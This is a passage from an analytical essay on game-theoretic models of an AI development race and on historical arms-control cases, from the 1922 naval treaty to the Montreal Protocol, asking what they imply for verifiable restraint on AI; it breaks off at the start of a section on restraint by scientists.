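A state that loses the race without a catastrophe gets 1 − W, and a catastrophe gives both states −C. Pausing carries no risk of catastrophe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. The 15 percent is Roussel and colleagues' own judgement about the tail risk, based on surveys of AI researchers, none of which produced that exact figure. In one survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

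A state prefers to pause against a pausing rival if

C > [W / (1 − s)] · [1 − exp(−B)] · L − 1

Here s is 0.85, the chance that racing ends safely, and L is the state's chance of losing if both choose the same policy. B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ. Pausing against a rival that races takes a higher cost:

C > [s·W / (1 − s)] · [exp(B) − 1] · L − 1

These conditions produce four "worlds", depending on which ones each state meets. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race. Trust is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does too. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and has a comfortable lead, but the laggard takes the chance to overtake it.

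With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, which are the values in Roussel and colleagues' main example, the formulas give:

| Frontrunner's chance of winning on equal terms | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50% (parity)** | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | none | C above 8.9 |
| **79%** | C below 3.1 | none | none | C above 3.1 |
| **95%** | none | none | C below 3.9 | C above 3.9 |

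Roussel and colleagues conclude that near-parity is the most dangerous position. A frontrunner with a 95 percent chance of winning can pause even while the laggard races, but a frontrunner with a close rival cannot. The table complicates this slightly. A race remains possible at the highest costs, up to 8.9, when the two sides are exactly equal. But the range of costs at which a race is the only stable outcome is widest when one side has a small lead, because the laggard then has more reason to rush and the leader is still not secure enough to ignore it.

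A smaller prize makes pausing easier. At parity, reducing the prize, W, from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect, because a state that doubts it would win is less tempted to sprint. So evidence that a race is close and winnable may do harm even if nobody's view of the catastrophe changes.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but their model depends on how governments weigh that concern against winning. President Trump's answer to Amodei, that whoever wins AI wins, seems to reflect a high value placed on winning (W) more than a high perceived cost of losing control (C).

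### Racing against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, so each can slow down, watch its rival and speed up again, which a state that chooses only once cannot do. Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold also rises, at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate at which disasters arrive, can rise with the distance above the threshold.

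Before any disaster, a firm's profit is exp(αA − βA′), where A is its own capability and A′ is its rival's. α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance together. The firms discount the future at rate r.

Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, and start both firms level with safety. If they pace, they advance at the speed of safety and run no risk. Their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5, so each firm's future, per unit of current profit, is worth

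1 / [r − g(α − β)] = 1 / 2.5 = 0.400

If both race, profits grow at α − β = 1 until disaster strikes:

1 / [r − (α − β) + 0.9] = 1 / 2.9 = 0.345

Each firm does better if both pace. Whether they will depends on two cutoffs for the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth what it actually is. (With a constant hazard, the two are the same.)

| Effective hazard | With g = 0.5 | Equilibria |
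|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | below 0.5 | Racing only |
| **Between the cutoffs** | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | above 1.0 | Pacing only |

In these equilibria, each firm's choice depends only on where both firms and safety currently stand. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is below that cutoff, both firms do better by racing, and people who think slowing down is a mistake would place AI in this range. But the calculation includes only the firms' profits, so a disaster that killed millions of people would count only as the two firms' lost earnings. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took wider losses into account.

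The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up when it alone slows to the speed of safety. Above this cutoff, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

A hazard of 0.9 lies between the cutoffs, so pacing and racing are both equilibria, although both firms prefer pacing. Suppose one firm is level with the safety threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 time units. If both then pace, the leader gets about 0.370, compared with 0.345 from racing immediately. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety and gets only 0.340. The leader therefore does better to slow down only if it expects the rival to pace too.

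Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. At g = 0.9 they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing would be the only equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.9. Safety research therefore affects the incentive to race as well as the danger of racing. But it may not be enough by itself to prevent a race, because if the hazard starts at zero and rises with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close g gets to 1.

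In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patience favours pacing or makes no difference, because patient firms give more weight to the higher hazards later in a race. Patience had the opposite effect in the previous section, where a permanent victory was worth most to a patient player. In their model, nobody wins outright. A leader earns more than its rival, but the rival stays in business and the danger continues.

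Firms are also less willing to pace if both are already above the threshold, because they have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, losing growth while they remain exposed to disaster. In the example, tied firms will wait only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 time units. Otherwise they prefer to keep racing, even though both would have paced if they had started level with safety.

### Models that rivals cannot see

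In the analysis so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. But AI companies develop and use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between building a model and deploying it. A model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when it is deployed.

The firms agree to pace, and each will race forever once it sees that the other has cheated. A cheat races in secret for L time units and builds up a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival then starts racing too, but at the same top speed it never closes the gap. With the figures above, cheating is worth

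(1 − exp(−2.4L)) / 2.4 + exp(−2.4L) / 2.9

The first term is the profit from the time before the rival responds and the second is the profit afterwards.

| Lag before the rival sees | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| **0.25** | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| **0.5** | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| **0.61** | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| **1** | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is at most about 0.61. At that lag, the hidden lead raises the cheat's profits about 36 percent above those in a level race, for as long as no disaster happens.

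The time unit is abstract, so 0.61 does not mean seven months. If firms discounted the future at 30 percent a year, one unit would be ten years and the limit about six years. But the same conversion implies a 9 percent annual risk of disaster from racing, and that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by only about 20 percent a year. Nobody knows the right figures for AI, but the way the limit changes with the hazard carries over, and it implies that transparency matters most where the danger is moderate. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the longest lag at which pacing holds is about 0.09 time units. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, pacing holds at any lag, because cheating is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if the rival never responds.

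Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company. They probably understate how serious the lag is, because they assume that internal models create no risk until deployment. A company could lose control of a system that it uses only for its own research.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, treats stopping as irreversible and assumes that each firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay. If firms learn too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If they learn quickly, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second.

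They then add doubt about the rival. Each firm thinks the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops whatever happens. In the version where two rational firms would be willing to stop at once, the result depends on how much they trust each other to be rational:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to ruin are both equilibria.
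- With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small in every equilibrium.

Better monitoring can backfire at intermediate trust. When a firm can quickly see that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for confirmation, so it may no longer be willing to stop first. If both firms wait, the equilibrium with early stopping disappears. It returns once detection is fast enough. Armstrong and his co-authors found a different danger of transparency, which is that firms could learn how close the race is.

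### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium exists whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing, provided they start level with safety and can see each other. Under these conditions, the firms can achieve restraint if both want it, although they may still end up in the racing equilibrium. Others have argued that restraint can be impossible even when everyone wants it.

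Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argued that AI development meets five conditions: there are many independent actors; each can restrain itself or accelerate, and accelerating harms the others; each does better by accelerating, whatever the others do; all would prefer universal restraint to universal acceleration; and nobody can enforce an agreement. If so, universal acceleration is the only equilibrium. The argument depends mostly on the claim that each actor always does better by accelerating. Dasdan reasoned that an actor that accelerates while its rivals hold back may capture the whole market, and one that holds back while they accelerate becomes obsolete.

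A revision in November 2026 weakened the claim. Universal acceleration is the only equilibrium if each actor does better by accelerating whatever the others do, but Dasdan now says the paper shows only that this condition is plausible. If no actor would gain by accelerating alone, universal restraint is an equilibrium too, and the problem is assuring each actor that the others will hold back. The revision also cites a RAND Corporation model by Abraham and colleagues in which the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma for some parameter values and an assurance game for others.

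In making the case for a tragedy, Dasdan argues that everyone would prefer universal restraint because a catastrophe would not spare the winner and a technological lead may be temporary. But these two points also reduce what an actor gains by racing alone, which is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used them against the prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma holds only if the danger is large enough that everyone would regret a general race, but small enough that each actor would still race if the others held back.

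In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises of those who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and care above all about survival. They derive three dangers for the racing state from these premises. Nuclear-armed rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. And whoever commanded the system could overthrow the state's own government. A state that expected its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

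Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. A state gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraint alone, if one follows their description. (Their printed table has these last two the wrong way round, which would make restraint the better choice in every case.) With these payoffs in Askell and colleagues' inequality, restraint is rational if

10p > 2p + (1 − p), that is, p > 1/9 ≈ 0.11

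An 11 percent chance that the rival will hold back is enough to justify holding back too, so Katzke and Futerman say that verification can be far from perfect.

But another example in the same paper points the other way. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous. If it cares only about survival, it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Both examples are stag hunts, but they differ in how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race together. A government that fears being left at a rival's mercy is likely to think the difference is large. Identifying the situation as a stag hunt therefore shows that trust could work, but gives little indication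 of how much trust it would take.

The two camps disagree about whether a state or company would still race if it were certain that its rivals were holding back. Dasdan's original argument requires that it would, while Katzke and Futerman say that it would not. The answer depends on whether the winner can expect to control what it builds and keep what it wins. Even *Why AGI is not like climate change*, which treats AI as a permanent prisoner's dilemma, allows that it would become a stag hunt if racers came to doubt that they could control what they were building.

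At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause provided that all his rivals were certain to join it. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so", and Amodei's agreement. If both men meant what they said, they have the preferences of players in a stag hunt. But their answers are weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by persuading its rivals that it was willing to pause.

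### What the equations cannot supply

These models all take the danger of racing as an input rather than estimating it, and their results are sensitive to it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the same number sets both the risk of racing and the speed it brings, so a less risky race is automatically a slower one. If racing brought the same speed but carried a 1 percent risk instead of 15 percent, the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable at parity would rise from 1.6 to about 38. Someone who thinks loss of control would mean extinction might put the cost at 38 or far higher, while someone who expects a serious but recoverable accident would not. More game theory will not settle which of them is right.

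The models also mostly assume that the players agree about the danger. Suppose two states are at parity in the same model, and one puts the harm from a catastrophe at 5 while the other puts it at 1. The worried state would pause if its rival did, but the confident state races regardless, so the worried state races too. Roussel and colleagues leave to future work both differing beliefs and the contests within governments between parties and officials, some of whom will not look beyond the next election.

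Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams usually make a race more dangerous, and Roussel and colleagues expect the same for a moratorium. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, the limit on how far firms push the technology holds for any number of firms, provided they can see every stop immediately and know each other to be rational. The last firm still racing would choose to stop, so the one before it can stop safely, and so on back to the first. This reasoning fails if one firm cannot see the others or does not trust them.

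A model with two equilibria cannot show which one real people would reach, so researchers have begun to run versions of the race game with volunteers in laboratories.

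## Arms races and treaties between states

Governments have often had to choose between racing and restraint, over warships, bombs and pollutants. Six well-known cases, from the battleship limits of 1922 to the protection of the ozone layer, allow a rough test of the three conditions. For each case, we ask whether the parties shared an aim, had a workable plan and could verify each other's compliance. We also ask whether a dominant power enforced the plan and whether the restraint lasted.

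### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were all building expensive new battleships. On February 6, 1922, they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy, and the five governments exchanged ratifications on August 17, 1923, according to HM Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships, in a ratio of 5 for Britain, 5 for the United States, 3 for Japan, and about 1.7 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons.

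The signatories all wanted to save money but disagreed about who should dominate the Pacific. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a smaller fleet because the Americans would have to shrink theirs too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Other Japanese officers wanted parity with the United States, and they gained influence as the military took over Japanese politics. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

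The treaty provided for no inspections, which governments thought they could do without. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one soon "from one source or another" (quoted in Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*).

A ship's weight was harder to judge from outside. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites a Japanese and an Italian cruiser that were each about 20 percent heavier than announced, and a historian's finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, though the US Navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. The paper also lists the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began building it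 in 1937, after the limits had lapsed.

The British had judged in advance that small violations would matter little and that spies would notice large ones. The treaty ended because Japan openly left it. Better inspection would not have prevented that, because Japan's new leaders no longer wanted what the treaty offered.

### The atomic bomb, 1946

On June 14, 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onward. It would inspect countries for secret nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States, which then had fewer than a dozen bombs, would give them up once the system was running.

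Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban and destroy all nuclear weapons first and discuss controls afterwards, and the veto would remain. Each government wanted the other to carry out its side of the deal first, which is the problem Hobbes described. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly with no assurance that Soviet scientists had stopped work. The commission approved the American plan on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

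This is the only one of the six cases in which a government proposed creating a real enforcer. The proposal still required trust, because the Soviet government expected the United States and its friends, who had a majority in the United Nations, to control the enforcer. The United States, then the only nuclear power, did not try to impose the plan by force.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests was alarming people around the world. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union stopped testing, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). That summer experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. In August President Dwight Eisenhower committed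 the United States to halting tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three stopped after a burst of last-minute tests.

The moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty. Meanwhile the negotiators argued about how to tell a small underground test from an earthquake, and how many times a year inspectors could visit to find out. They came close to an agreement in the spring of 1960, but the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations worsened. On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

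By the end of 1962 the dispute over inspections had narrowed to a difference of a few a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hinted that he might accept two or three, and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but they never agreed on a number. Khrushchev later wrote that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

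The three governments avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, which required inspectors to verify. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on August 5, 1963, banned explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory. The three have kept to the treaty, but they moved their tests underground and went on developing weapons. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

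The two superpowers had no enforcer above them, but they hoped to restrain other states. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that they used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance of world politics. Kennedy saw the test ban as a way to isolate China, and his envoy in Moscow sounded out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese bomb project. Khrushchev did not take up the idea, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

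### Why inspections are hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman built a general theory around worries like Khrushchev's. In their model, one state could arm in secret while the other looks for signs of it. If the periods are short enough to ignore discounting, a deal holds when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]·S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the total the two states save by not arming or fighting, and is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off a cheating state would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

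A more valuable weapon needs closer monitoring. With λ = 0.1, S = 10 and k = 1, the deal holds as long as the chance of detection per period is at least 22 percent if G is 40, and at least 67 percent if G is 80.

Spies and satellites may be enough to detect cheating. If they are not, the state has to admit inspectors, who may also learn where its bases are vulnerable or how few weapons it has. Suppose any inspections with more than a 50 percent chance of detecting cheating would reveal so much that the other state would do better to attack or build up its own forces. A deal is then possible when G is 40 but not when it is 80. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and think it is the main reason arms control is rare.

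The trade-off explains why the powers could limit battleships between the wars but not armies or aircraft. Factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, so governments would have needed to inspect each other. Britain opposed inspections because they would have exposed how poorly armed it was.

The consequences were worse in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons, inspectors had to visit his palaces and question the office that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. Saddam had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. This misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion.

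A more hopeful result of the model is that a deal would be possible if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however valuable the forbidden weapon was and however slowly the other state could respond. That state would learn of a violation immediately, so it would be no worse off than if it had never made a deal. For AI, this suggests that rivals who can see each other's progress might reach an agreement even if the prize is decisive. But the result assumes that the deal itself does not slow the response, and a state that had disbanded its research teams during a pause might need months to rebuild them.

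### Missiles and inspectors, 1987 to 2019

The superpowers designed the inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty around the trade-off. During the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology and factories.

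In the second round the Americans proposed access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on December 8, 1987, banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations. The United States withdrew in August 2019, also complaining that China,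 which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

The treaty removed a whole class of missiles and lasted more than thirty years. The alleged cheating came to light after inspections had stopped. Continued inspections might not have caught it, because inspectors visited only listed sites and a new missile could be developed elsewhere.

### Biological weapons since 1972

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His scientific advisers had told him that germs were slow, unreliable and unpredictable on the battlefield, and the United States could deter attacks with nuclear weapons anyway. In August 1971 the two governments released identical drafts of a treaty. Both seem to have treated it mainly as a step towards talks on nuclear weapons (Bidgood and Revill, 2026, *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*).

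The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

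The United States had tried to show its good faith by publicising the destruction of its stocks and inviting a Soviet minister to a converted facility. A Russian scholar later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the Americans did.

Coe and Vaynman's theory does not quite fit the biological weapons treaty. Outsiders could not observe biological weapons work and the treaty did not provide for inspections, so the theory predicts no deal, yet the superpowers made one. The United States probably agreed because it no longer wanted the weapons. It had little to gain from cheating, and because it had nuclear weapons, it thought Soviet cheating would do it little harm. A government would be very unlikely to accept a treaty without inspections for a technology it thought decisive.

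### The ozone layer since 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and poorer countries got ten more years. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

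The Montreal Protocol gave countries two reasons to join. Members could not buy CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later could not sell to them either. These trade measures address Barrett's problem of countries that benefit from a treaty without joining it. From 1990, a fund financed by richer countries also paid poorer members' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol, and countries have phased out nearly 99 percent of the substances it banned.

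Governments report their own production of CFCs, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. Detection took about six years. That delay did limited harm to the ozone layer, which changes slowly, but it would make an agreement on AI nearly worthless.

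### Do states keep only easy promises?

Countries generally comply with treaties, even though violators rarely face punishment under them. Some scholars, such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, concluded that enforcement matters little. They argued that most violations come from ambiguous rules, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and that countries should deal with them through discussion and technical help.

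Downs and colleagues reply that governments choose which treaties to sign. They compare them to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still plays few wrong notes because it has switched to easier music. The important measure is a treaty's depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their model of two countries cutting tariffs, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

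Their examples include SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons that would have let the number of weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent. They also call the Montreal Protocol shallow, since most of the reduction in CFCs came before countries ratified it. That judgement fits the original protocol better than the complete phase-out that followed. The phase-out came with trade measures and a fund, which supports their wider argument that deeper cooperation needs stronger incentives.

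The INF Treaty is harder for them to explain, because it was deep and had no formal penalties. They suggest that the Soviet political system was changing so much that the earlier arms race is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. This may be true, but if they can discount every deep agreement this way, their argument becomes difficult to disprove.

If every AI company keeps an agreement to test its models before release, that may only mean the agreement requires tests they would have run anyway.

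### Building trust with unilateral steps

Around 1960 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to begin cooperating without first negotiating a treaty. He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a peaceful policy and takes a step large enough for the other to notice but too small to endanger itself. It invites the rival to respond but doesn't demand a particular response. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If not, the first side continues with small steps for a while, and it answers any aggression firmly but in proportion.

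In *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, Bunn (2023) credits this idea with influencing Kennedy. In June 1963 Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The test ban followed within two months, and both sides then announced cuts in their production of nuclear material without negotiating the details.

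Gestures that require little sacrifice may not build trust, because a state that plans to cheat can make them too. Kydd (2000) showed that costly signals can build trust if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Suppose that winning a rival's trust is worth 6 to a sincere state and 3 to one that plans to cheat. Only the sincere state would then make a gesture that required giving up 4. But if the cheat expects to gain 6 or more by exploiting that trust, it will make any gesture the sincere state would. Costly signals may therefore be least convincing when the winner of a race would gain the greatest advantage.

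The strongest evidence for unilateral steps comes from 1991. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert, whether or not the Soviet Union reciprocated. On October 5, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps. Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear reductions ever.

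Gorbachev had been less successful with his own moratorium on nuclear tests, which began in August 1985 and lasted nineteen months. The United States conducted more than 20 tests in that time. President Ronald Reagan said the Soviets had already finished their tests and wanted to stop the Americans from catching up. His officials also remembered how the Soviet Union had ended the earlier moratorium in 1961, and were determined "never to be taken in again".

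Bidgood and Revill compare the two episodes. In 1991 relations were already warm, both sides had largely finished modernising their weapons and both wanted to save money. In 1985 the two governments distrusted each other and the United States was in the middle of a nuclear build-up. Gorbachev's moratorium was also easy to reverse, and he announced it publicly a day after telling Reagan, which made it look like propaganda. The moratorium may still have helped revive talks on testing limits, but unilateral steps seem to work best between rivals who already have some trust.

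New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its limits for another year, and in March an analyst writing in Bidgood and Revill's study judged that Russia still appeared to be doing so to some extent.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. AI has features of both. Only a few companies and states can train the most capable models, and they need huge data centres that satellites can see. But the same data centre can serve customers, test a model for safety or train a more dangerous one, which makes AI more like the aircraft industry of the 1920s than like warship building. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell these uses apart might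 also learn trade or military secrets.

Monitoring for an AI agreement could, like the sensor in the INF Treaty, reveal only what the agreement requires. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) discusses hardware that would automatically alert an international authority if it detected unauthorised code. But limits on visible equipment can shift competition to what the agreement leaves unrestricted. After 1922 navies competed in building cruisers, and AI developers with a fixed amount of computing power could compete by finding more efficient training methods.

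Unlike missiles or battleships, trained AI models can be copied. Anyone who steals one can run it on other computers, even after the original is deleted. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warns that arms control is harder to sustain when many actors can obtain a technology and one actor's defection gives others a reason to defect. An agreement on training would therefore also depend on keeping trained models secure.

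Companies also have a financial reason not to restrain AI. Governments saved money by building fewer battleships and missiles. Companies earned money from CFCs, but they could sell substitutes. A company that slows its AI development has no obvious substitute to sell, and slowing down would also delay AI's benefits to everyone else.

The danger from AI is also less certain than the danger from fallout, which scientists could measure. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which is somewhat encouraging. But scientists could measure the hole, and AI developers have no comparable measurement of how close they are to losing control.

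Because there are so few leading powers, the United States and China could begin with an agreement between themselves. *Governing dual-use technologies* notes that two-party agreements can avoid gridlock but may break down over unrelated events, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The loss of a U-2 spy plane had a similar effect on the test ban talks in 1960.

### What selected cases can prove

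Six famous cases cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because historians write about treaties that governments signed or nearly signed and leave out the negotiations that, as Fearon noted, never began. Experience with verification also comes mostly from nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two major ones for other weapons.

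The test ban and the INF Treaty are enough to show that hostile powers can restrain themselves for decades without a dominant power to enforce the limits. Rivals also do not need to agree about the future of the world. The superpowers agreed only that certain tests and missiles were making both of them less safe. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) explains that policymakers often pursued disarmament, stability and national advantage in the same negotiation.

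Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its rivals want to overturn the existing order. Japan's conduct in the 1930s supports his argument, but "impossible" is too strong, because both superpowers destroyed missiles after 1987.

The American think tank NIPP (2026) objects on more practical grounds that Washington is slow to act on cheating because it wants to protect the negotiations. Detecting a violation does little good unless a government is willing to respond, and the United States has sometimes been slow to do so. It waited five years after publicly accusing Russia before it left the INF Treaty, and domestic politics slowed its response to Japan's violations between the wars.

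| Case | Shared aim | Workable plan | Verification | Dominant enforcer | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naval limits, 1922** | Saving money | Yes, for the largest ships | Spies and open shipyards | No | About 14 years |
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | Partial | No agreement on who went first | International inspectors proposed | Proposed | Never began |
| **Test moratorium, 1958** | Less fallout | No agreement on permanent terms | From outside only | No | Nearly 3 years |
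| **Partial test ban, 1963** | Less fallout, fewer nuclear powers | Yes, without underground tests | From outside only | No | Yes, among the first three members |
| **Biological weapons, 1972** | Mostly on paper | A ban without checks | None | No | No, the Soviet Union cheated |
| **INF Treaty, 1987** | Fewer missiles in Europe | Yes | On-site inspections until 2001 | No | Until 2019, with alleged cheating |
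| **Montreal Protocol, 1987** | Protecting the ozone layer | Yes, with trade measures and a fund | National reports and air measurements | No, but members restricted trade | Yes, with one serious lapse |

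## Restraint by scientists and industries

Unlike a state, a profession or an industry has a government above it that can order it to hold back. If it holds back without being told to, it may be acting out of conviction or trying to avoid such an order. Records from four scientific fields and two industries are good enough to give some evidence of which motive was at work.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

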